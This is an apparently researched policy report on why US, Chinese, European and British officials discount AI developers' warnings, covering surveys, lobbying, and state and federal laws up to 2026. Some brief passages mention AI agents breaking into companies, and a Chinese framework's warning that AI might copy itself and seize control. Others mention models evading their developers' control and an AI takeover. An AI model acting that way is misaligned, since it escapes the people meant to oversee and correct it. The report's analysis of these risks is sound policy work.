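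Their expectations for 2025 to 2050 were fairly bleak. Across both waves combined, 83% thought AI would increase surveillance, 69% thought it would increase misinformation and 64% expected worse data security. Fewer were worried about jobs, with 48% expecting fewer jobs in their community and 17% expecting more. Some of their other worries were on a much larger scale than automation. 56% thought AI would make a war between great powers more likely, and 53% thought it would weaken American democracy. They were hopeful mainly about innovation and, to a lesser degree, transport and infrastructure.

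The survey doesn't show whether these officials believed AI posed a risk of extinction or loss of control, because neither was among the 17 effects it covered. To keep the survey short, each person saw only a random selection of the questions about effects, so those percentages come from fewer people than the full sample.

The share of respondents who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. With about 500 people in each wave, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about six points. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, but the difference between those two increases was not statistically significant.

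The survey gives only mixed support for the idea that officials wanted more regulation because ChatGPT had changed what they expected AI to do. Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in officials' expectations about any of the specific effects, from surveillance to war. But officials' overall view of AI's impact up to 2100 got much worse. In 2022, 37% expected it to be positive and 35% negative, while in 2023 only 22% expected it to be positive and 55% negative. That question also measured the outcome of a separate experiment, which makes the comparison less reliable. The two waves also surveyed different people, so the results can't show which individuals changed their minds. Officials may have wanted more regulation simply because they were suddenly hearing about AI every day, even if their detailed predictions stayed the same.

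These officials' policy preferences also differed by party. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about most of AI's effects, but Democrats were more supportive of nearly every policy.

Just over half of them (52%) also said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they would. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked about international conflict and great-power war. Most didn't expect to make decisions about AI soon, so they had little reason to study it. Lack of knowledge describes this group better than disbelief does. Hatz and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to state or federal officials, and the second wave of the survey is now more than three years old.

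### Officials who expected AGI

Some senior officials came to expect very powerful AI before the public did. According to Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)*, Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former special adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in a 2025 interview that the government was actively preparing for AGI. Buchanan thought AGI might be only a few years away and would probably arrive during Trump's second term. Klein had been hearing the same from people in AI companies and government agencies.

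Buchanan's forecast was close to those of the developers, so at least one senior official in Washington had taken AGI seriously. But he had already left office when he gave the interview, and the new president revoked Biden's order on AI oversight soon after taking over. The new administration's advisers were free to ignore whatever Biden's advisers had learned.

Officials can also expect AGI without fearing it. In a LessWrong forum discussion of the interview, titled *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, one reader described Vice President JD Vance as believing both that AI would be extremely powerful and that it required no safety measures. This is the reader's interpretation of Vance's public remarks, and the reader admitted that Vance might privately think something else. The two beliefs are consistent, however, because someone who expects AI to bring enormous power and assumes that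 its owner will stay in control has a strong reason to want it first.

Contrary to the developers, Eryk Salvaggio argues in Tech Policy Press' *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent* that policymakers around the world believe in AGI too readily. He says a politician facing many connected problems may "crave the answer these companies are selling", and that the companies need people to believe in the promise of AGI because their investment depends on it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI makes AI seem inevitable, which gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives. It describes the US government under both Biden and Trump as the industry's "chief enabler".

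Salvaggio's argument about timing has become much less convincing, because AI agents have since broken into real companies and developers have reported that AI is speeding up its own development. His argument about motives is stronger. An official who learns about AGI mainly from the people selling it may adopt their optimism along with their forecasts. Salvaggio and the worried developers could both be right if officials have accepted the promise of AGI while discounting its dangers, which would describe the Action Plan quite well.

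### China

When Xi Jinping visited the White House on September 24, 2026, he and Trump publicly addressed the warnings together for the first time. Xi sounded more like Amodei that day than Trump did. He said the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to ensure that AI "is always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took to mean that he still opposed guardrails.

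Xi had reasons to say this whether or not he believed it. His government objects to American limits on chip exports, and a shared safety problem is a good argument for treating China as a partner. The phrase "human control" is also vague, and could refer to control of anything from autonomous weapons to a superintelligence.

Chinese technical documents are more explicit. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. Chinese scientists had also raised the issue. In March 2024, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao joined Western colleagues in Beijing in calling for a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Chinese experts and officials were therefore familiar with the idea of losing control of AI well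 before Xi's visit.

Concern about losing control of AI doesn't dominate Chinese policy, though. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan for applying AI across industry, science, consumer services and government. The plan called for the use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Like Washington, Beijing wants the benefits of AI quickly, but unlike Washington, it is willing to name loss of control as a risk.

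In China, the state has warned about AI's risks more than companies have, whereas in the United States companies issue the warnings and the president dismisses them. Chinese companies have also said less about the risks than their American rivals. Peng Zhang of Z.ai, who signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, seems to be an exception among their chief executives.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

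European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the EU's annual budget conference in May 2025 that the Commission expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. She said people had once expected this around 2050. More than a year after the speech, the Commission, which is the EU's executive, called for global rules on AI.

Dozens of scientists later signed an open letter asking her to retract the statement. They objected that it relied largely on remarks by the heads of technology companies, including Amodei, Altman and Huang. This is probably the clearest case of what Salvaggio describes, because the most senior official in Brussels had accepted the developers' timetable, too easily in her critics' view.

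Von der Leyen used the prediction to argue for a budget that could adapt more quickly, since nobody could know where innovation would lead, not to warn about extinction. Her speech is more evidence that officials can accept developers' predictions of what AI will be able to do without sharing their fears.

Talk of catastrophic AI risk reached the top of the British government early. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, observed in September 2023 that ideas about superintelligence were gaining prominence in high-level policy discussions, citing Sunak's remarks after he met the heads of AI companies. Keir Starmer's government has since put more emphasis on growth and security. In January 2025 it adopted an AI Opportunities Action Plan, and a month later it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute still studies catastrophic risks, so British government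 technical staff and worried developers probably agree more with each other than either group does with Trump.

### Where the gap is wide, narrow or reversed

Leaders and developers differ little on how powerful AI will become. Trump, Buchanan and von der Leyen all expected AI to transform the world within years, and scientists complained that von der Leyen expected too much. The idea that officials see AI only as chatbots fits some less informed officials better than it fits these leaders. Telling Trump that AI will be immensely powerful would give him no new reason to slow down, because he already believes it and sees it as a reason to speed up.

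The gap is also fairly narrow on deliberate misuse. The White House has blocked models over fears of hacking, Michael worries about weaponization, and the Action Plan covers biosecurity. Developers and officials agree that attacks could be serious, though they may disagree about who should be responsible for preventing them.

The White House and the worried developers disagree most about loss of control. Trump calls it a hoax, while Christiano sees a substantial chance of it happening very soon. Some members of Congress are closer to Christiano's view. The gap is partly reversed in China, where the state names loss of control as a danger but most companies rarely discuss it in public. Trump accepts that AI will be powerful, so his disbelief must come from doubts about the people giving the warning, their evidence, or whether anything so powerful could act without an owner.

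## Why do many officials discount the warnings?

Officials who dismiss the warnings usually say that the companies have selfish motives or that slowing down would let China take the lead. Their words and actions suggest that they sincerely believe both. There is also fair evidence that many members of Congress, at least until 2026, judged AI by the chatbots they knew. A focus on the next election and a shortage of technical staff are plausible explanations too, but the evidence for them is weak. Stated reasons can still be pretexts, since someone who already wants to beat China has a motive to find the companies insincere.

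### Suspicion of the companies' motives

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made the fullest case against the companies. He thought Amodei's proposal to slow down looked like regulatory capture, because rules written now could protect the leading companies and hold back newer ones. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and opposed any approval process that would replace product liability, the law that lets people sue the maker of a harmful product.

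Economists have worried about regulatory capture since at least 1971, when George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation themselves. When Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco in 2009, the market leader, Philip Morris, supported the law, and critics nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

Trump made a simpler version of this argument. Garekar quotes him asking when anyone had ever seen "the leaders of an industry call for regulation" that could drive them into bankruptcy. He concluded that the warnings were a hoax. But Amodei and Altman wanted limits that would apply to their rivals too, and had not asked for anything that would bankrupt them. A company that slows down alone loses customers, but it can keep its place if its rivals also slow down. An executive could therefore ask for shared limits out of either sincere concern or self-interest.

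Sacks also told the companies to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic", since they would face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He may be right, but this argument is inconsistent with calling the danger a hoax, because executives would fear those lawsuits only if they thought such an attack could happen.

Critics on the left suspect a different commercial motive. Nicolas Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making. His *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) contrasts the AI industry with the tobacco industry, whose executives met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, instead steer attention toward enormous future risks, which makes present ones look small. He notes that US government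 documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the Statement on AI Risk and praising the industry's voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the AI Act. He thinks the executives more likely noticed that the story worked than planned it together.

*AGI Hype*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI companies might profit from talking about AGI. If governments write rules for AGI and it never arrives, companies can sell ordinary AI under loose rules. If governments regulate ordinary AI, the rules affect the products companies already sell. Nobody can say what would happen to profits if AGI did arrive, so talking about it looks like the more profitable choice. This assumes that rules aimed at AGI would not affect current products, which is doubtful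 because mandatory testing before release would delay them. *AGI Hype* also concedes that we cannot infer anyone's intentions from their incentives.

The timing of the warnings doesn't fit the theory that companies invented them to influence regulators. Musk and Altman spoke of extinction in 2014 and 2015, before OpenAI had a product or anyone was drafting an AI Act. Most of the richest technology companies didn't adopt this supposed strategy either. The heads of Meta, Amazon and Nvidia played the danger down, although Nvidia would gain as much as anyone from hype about AI.

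Executives can sincerely fear AI and still use that fear to their advantage. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, analysts and former government evaluators say the companies are seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, shortly before the midterm elections and planned share sales. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years. The suspicion of self-interest is reasonable, but very little evidence supports the claim that the companies made the danger up.

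### Conduct that contradicts the words

Companies that warn of extinction are also spending heavily to build the technology they warn about. Axios observed that critics therefore "hear either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". The companies usually answer that careless developers would carry on if careful ones stopped. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wanted a "race to the top on safety", meaning it would show rivals that careful development can succeed commercially. This reasoning may be sincere, but it could justify almost any amount of racing, so outsiders have reason to ask what the company would refuse to do.

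In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It went public in November, and Nolan reports that it was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, before falling back toward $1 trillion. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because companies can be sued for hiding risks from investors and so tend to list every risk.

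The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that had organized the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, announced *The MisAnthropic Statement* in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Its signers said Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accused the company of using safety as branding, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

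The signers had little else in common. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that they ranged from Nobel and Turing Award winners to Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. They also included the psychologist Steven Pinker, a longtime skeptic of AI doom, and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants the world to stop building superintelligence.

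Anthropic's conduct is a good reason to trust it less, and an official could cite the statement as proof that the company's talk of safety is marketing. But it would be a mistake to cite the statement as proof that AI is safe, because many signers think the danger is at least as great as Anthropic says. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

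### How much should a warning change an official's mind?

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing, as when a passenger tells the driver that a truck is coming. It becomes less informative as their interests diverge. A costly signal is a statement backed by a sacrifice that an insincere speaker would be unlikely to make. A long car warranty is an example, because a company that sells bad cars would lose a lot of money on repairs.

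Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is high, and that a developer would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if it were. Let *f* be the probability that the developer would warn even if the risk were low. After hearing a warning, the official should believe:

P(high risk | warning) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *f*)

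If the risk is high in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds, the developer warns in 90 of those 100. If *f*, the chance of a warning when the risk is low, is 0.6 because warnings attract investors and attention, the developer also warns in 540 of the 900 low-risk worlds. Only 90 of the 630 warnings are then correct, so a warning raises the official's belief that the risk is high from 10% to about 14%. If *f* is 0.1, there are 90 correct warnings and 90 false ones, and a warning raises that belief to 50%.

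These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how two sensible officials could hear the same warning and react very differently. The hoax argument is wrong to treat an uninformative warning as a reason to lower the estimate to zero. If developers would warn just as often whether the risk was high or low, *f* would be 0.9 and the official's estimate should stay at 10%.

Repeated warnings help only if they are independent. Three independent warnings with *f* at 0.6 would raise the official's belief to about 27%, but warnings from three companies with the same motive to exaggerate might barely raise it past 14%. An official who started with a belief of one in a thousand would reach only about 0.9% after a warning with *f* at 0.1, so even a very credible speaker would probably not have persuaded Trump.

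Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic cost him his shares. He left after four months, and *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that the shares would have vested after six. He said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". If he had wanted to promote the company, he could have waited two months and kept the shares. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, which weakened his story but makes him more believable.

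His sacrifice has limited value as evidence, partly because he kept his equity in OpenAI and became famous. More importantly, giving up money is a good sign that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, many of whom joined because they were already worried about AI, so one of them might well resign in alarm even if the risk were low. Coxon's warning probably deserves more weight than the 14% case and less than the 50% case. The colleagues who publicly agreed with him while still working there add some support, although they had less to lose.

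An executive's call for binding rules on their own company can also be evidence that they believe their warnings, provided the rules could pass and would hurt the company. In September 2026 the president was rejecting almost any new regulation, so an executive risked very little by asking him for it. Actions are harder to fake than requests for regulation. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which would be expensive if the pause lasted more than a few days.

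### What have the companies lobbied for?

The capture argument is testable. If companies issue warnings to shut out competitors, they should push for rules that hurt smaller rivals and resist rules that mostly hurt themselves.

| Proposed rule | Likely effect on today's leading developers |
| --- | --- |
| License required before releasing a model | Helps them, unless small companies are exempt, because they can best afford the paperwork |
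| Antitrust exemption for agreements to slow down | Helps them, because it lets the leaders limit competition with one another |
| Federal law that overrides state laws | Helps them, especially if the federal law is weak |
| Testing and reporting duties for the largest developers only | Costs them, because start-ups escape |
| Liability for catastrophes | Costs them most, because they have the most powerful models and the most money to lose |
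| Speed limit on self-improving AI | Unclear, because followers could catch up, or the current ranking could freeze |

OpenAI's record fits the prediction fairly well. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for licensing, a position he later reversed. In June 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had pressed EU officials not to class general-purpose models as high-risk under the AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which applied only to very expensive models and so would have spared most start-ups. According to Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that wants federal law to override state AI laws.

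Still, this looks more like ordinary resistance to regulation than a plan to keep out rivals. Google and Meta, which warned less about AI's risks, did much the same. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

Anthropic's positions are harder to classify. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, the California law on safety frameworks and incident reports. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that the two companies backed opposing Illinois bills on liability for AI catastrophes in April 2026. Anthropic also disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire outside evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks (The Information, *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over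 State AI Safety Bill*). If the companies were trying to write one convenient set of rules for themselves, they would be unlikely to keep fighting each other over those rules.

Anthropic has also spent more on politics than OpenAI. According to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports that Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, a super PAC that supports AI regulation. Groups linked to Anthropic spent heavily to support Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress. He lost to an opponent who benefited from attacks by Leading the Future, a super PAC linked to OpenAI.

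Some lawmakers told Earle that Anthropic was using safety to shut out competitors. Anthropic's $40 million donation is large for a political campaign but only about 0.004% of a trillion-dollar company's value, so it doesn't show whether the company was sincere.

The best evidence for the capture argument came in October 2026, when Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk to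 the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, but the companies could pay them, as long as payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

The "imminent" requirement is harder to meet than the damage threshold, because Amodei was warning about future models and arguing that people needed to act before they existed. The botnet he described in September would have exceeded the damage threshold many times over. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was.

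Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language for a few offices that had asked for it. He said it left out some things the company wanted, and that the ideas in Amodei's essay on pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that lawmakers treat a circulated draft as what a company is asking for. That seems right. The company evidently saw a problem too, since it promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

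Even so, the draft would have required regular outside evaluations of Anthropic itself, and many of the draft's critics wanted more regulation, whereas Sacks wanted less. An official who read it could reasonably conclude that Anthropic bargains in its own interest, but the draft gives no reason to think that the company invented the danger.

### Disagreement among experts

Officials who doubt the companies can easily find experts who doubt them too. *AGI Hype* cites a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the question was about one route to AGI, not about danger, and respondents answered it before AI agents began breaking into companies in 2026.

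The best-developed alternative to the warnings is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world much as electricity did, over decades. In their view, an invention has little effect until businesses build useful products from it and reorganize their work around them. That takes a long time however quickly the models improve, so people would have time to adapt. They recommend making society more resilient to accidents and attacks, and they are wary of drastic measures that concentrate control of AI in a few hands.

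This argument gives officials reasonable grounds to prefer ordinary regulation, but it applies better to hospitals and law firms than to AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research the day they finish it. An AI agent can also break into a server whether or not the server's owner has adopted AI.

Expert disagreement probably makes the warnings easier to dismiss, but there is little evidence that it changed officials' minds. Trump and Sacks mostly talk about the motives behind the warnings and about China. Disagreement should also leave an official uncertain, but Sacks sounded much surer when he told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026), "I think this is becoming a panic."

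### Judging AI by ordinary chatbots

Most people use AI as a better search engine or for writing emails. Axios contrasts a manager who uses it this way and doesn't understand the hype with an Anthropic employee who spends all day with models the public hasn't seen. An official who uses AI like the manager could understandably find talk of extinction absurd.

There is some evidence that this happened in Congress. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* quotes an AI policy adviser who said in June 2025 that members generally did not seem to believe companies that said they were building superintelligence. This is one unnamed person's impression, published by campaigners who want superintelligence stopped, but it does concern the officials in question.

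Officials' reactions to Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April 2026, are better evidence. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" after the announcement, most noticeable among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. Demonstrated hacking brought about a change that years of warnings had not. If officials had disbelieved the warnings only because they were suspicious of the companies, a new product from one of those companies should have made less difference.

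The shift covered only dangers that officials could see, such as hacking, and not loss of control. Nobody can demonstrate an AI takeover safely, so officials who wait for a comparable demonstration may not get one in time to act.

### China, growth and elections

Fear of China is the best-supported explanation for the White House's position, given how consistently Trump returns to it. It mainly explains why he won't slow down, but it may also affect what he believes. Because he says the warnings help China, anyone in his administration who accepts them risks appearing to take China's side.

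The developers helped spread the fear of China. In January 2026 Amodei cited authoritarian rivals as a reason not to slow down. Coxon told Axios that "excessive paranoia of China" sometimes seemed to exist inside the companies, and that this helped people justify pushing ahead. An official who had listened to the industry for years would have heard the case for racing from the same people who later asked to slow down.

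Economic growth gives officials another reason to doubt the warnings. ABC News notes that AI has been a major driver of recent US growth and that Trump has struck deals tying the economy more closely to technology companies. A serious slowdown in AI would have an immediate economic cost that voters would notice. It is hard to know how much this influences Trump's beliefs, since he would have the same incentive to reject regulation even if he privately took the danger seriously.

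Warnings like Amodei's concern dangers well within Trump's term, so the usual argument that politicians neglect disasters that might happen after they leave office no longer applies to them. The 2026 midterms also pushed many lawmakers to pay attention. Garekar found them under growing pressure to act as the public soured on AI and data centers. Senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI kill switch. Elections may still discourage the slow work of writing a good law, but in 2026 they gave politicians a reason to repeat the warnings.

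### Too few people who can check

Congress has had little in-house technical help since it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Lawmakers who can't evaluate a claim about AI have to rely on someone else, and the industry readily offers its help. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from companies such as Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. Some of the aides worked for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. Their hosts were lobbying Congress to override state AI rules, so the aides probably heard little about why AI might need stricter ones.

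The trip shows that the companies had access to the aides, but it is not known whether it changed the aides' views. The same companies could also have lobbied a better-staffed Congress. Lack of expertise is an even weaker explanation for the White House's view. The administration already tests some companies' models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Trump can call almost any AI executive.

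Officials without the means to check may assume somebody else is handling the problem. The campaigners say they often meet policymakers in Washington who believe the companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry tell them regulation will fix things. They quote Google's Sundar Pichai, who called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as it grew, which lawmakers have no reason to do if they believe the companies are in control.

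## How has the gap shaped regulation?

Most American AI laws deal with harms that people have already suffered, such as fake sexual images or chatbots that encouraged self-harm. Very few deal with catastrophe, and those mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report accidents. Officials' disbelief in the developers' warnings may explain part of this pattern, but it can't explain all of it, because Congress has also failed to pass laws on dangers that nearly all its members accept. The gap's influence is easier to see in which state laws the White House has chosen to fight.

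### What do AI laws cover?

State legislatures have passed most American AI laws. MultiState.ai, which tracks state policy, counted 1,208 AI bills in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*, nearly twice as many as in 2024. States enacted 144 of them.

| What the law does | State laws enacted in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Restricts deepfakes and similar misuse | 67 |
| Puts duties on private companies that build or use AI | 28 |
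| Imposes no duties (for example, sets up a study group) | 27 |
| Covers only the government's own use of AI | 22 |

Only two of the 144 laws, about 1.4%, dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models. That share overstates the neglect, because many of the other laws impose no requirements on AI companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counted only bills likely to affect private companies directly. It found 210 in 2025. Twenty passed, and the two frontier laws were a tenth of those. The number of laws is also a poor guide to their effect, because a few companies build nearly all frontier models and a single Californian law can apply to most of those companies.

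In 2026 state legislatures turned to chatbots. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws by July 1. Fourteen covered companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. Only California and New York had passed such laws in 2025. Most of the 14 new laws require a warning that the chatbot is not human, and steps to address self-harm and sexual content involving minors. At least six other laws restricted health insurers' use of AI. Babwah Brennen separately counted 28 laws on data centers. No state had yet enacted a new frontier safety law in 2026, although Illinois was about to.

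Near-term concerns don't always produce laws either. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed no newly enacted law on employment as of August 3. California's legislature then passed a bill to stop employers from firing or disciplining workers based solely on an automated decision, but in mid-September it was still awaiting the governor's signature. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that no other state has such a ban. Colorado greatly narrowed its 2024 law against discrimination by algorithms.

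Federal bills cover a similar range of subjects. Of the first dozen bills in American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, four are about jobs and training, two about children's use of chatbots, two about copyright and two about research funding. None is mainly about catastrophic risk. The sample is small, though, and the strongest bills on frontier AI came later in the year.

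Hardly any of these bills become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In August 2026, the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) was the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which targets sexual images shared without consent, including deepfakes. The tracker is selective, though, and Congress has also put rules on military and intelligence uses of AI into its annual defense bill.

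### Laws on catastrophic risk

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, was stricter than any frontier AI law a US state has enacted since. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue over an imminent threat to public safety.

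Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size without considering how people would use them, and said that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report warned of "irreversible harms" and proposed rules on safety, transparency and whistleblowers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists it among the main policy events of 2025. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which did much of what the experts proposed. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. According to Botero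 and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, a catastrophe under the law is a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter than California's law when legislators passed it in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the condition that legislators amend it to nearly match California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, about 0.0001% of the value of a trillion-dollar company.

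Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. It requires the largest developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed this one. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that the company called this approach "reverse federalism", meaning that rules in a handful of big states become national rules in practice.

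All three state laws rely mainly on transparency. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls this the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is probably right, since a company can't easily drop published safety commitments unnoticed. But information helps only if somebody can act on it. A student's opinion column in The Progressive objected that California receives reports of AI catastrophes after they happen, while no government body has the power to respond. The developers warned in September of systems that might spread through the internet faster than anyone could stop them, so a report two weeks later would be of little use.

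The European Union's AI Act has more force. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. These duties began on August 2, 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026. It can restrict or recall a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue.

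Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported in the spring that EU negotiators had since reached a political agreement to modify and simplify other parts of the Act. The Commission's original proposal would have delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, by up to 16 months, but left the start date of the systemic-risk duties unchanged. This might suggest that European officials care about more than everyday harms, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the systemic-risk duties were already in force and would have been harder to postpone.

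### Federal policy stayed voluntary

The Trump administration's main response to the state laws was to try to stop them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order creating a task force to sue states over AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome". He also told the Commerce Department to look into withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. The administration argued that the order would help the country compete with China. According to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, governors and lawmakers in both parties objected, and many questioned whether the order was legal.

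On March 20, 2026, the administration released a policy framework that urged Congress to override state AI laws and called for AI to spread faster across the economy. A president can sue a state or withhold some money from it, but generally needs Congress, not just an executive order, to override its laws. Congress did not pass the override.

Trump's order in June partly changed the administration's direction. It asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, which Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treated as a major reversal. But *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that security agencies would get early access to the models most capable of hacking only if the developers agreed, and would have no authority to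 approve or block a release.

The White House took the same approach after the September warnings. On September 29, technology executives signed what *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) calls a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy.

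By December this voluntary system was becoming more demanding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. It also describes one bill, which would require government approval before every release, as a formal version of what the administration already does. A company that has seen the government block a rival's model may not feel free to refuse a review. Still, an informal system depends on who is in office and gives companies no published standard to meet.

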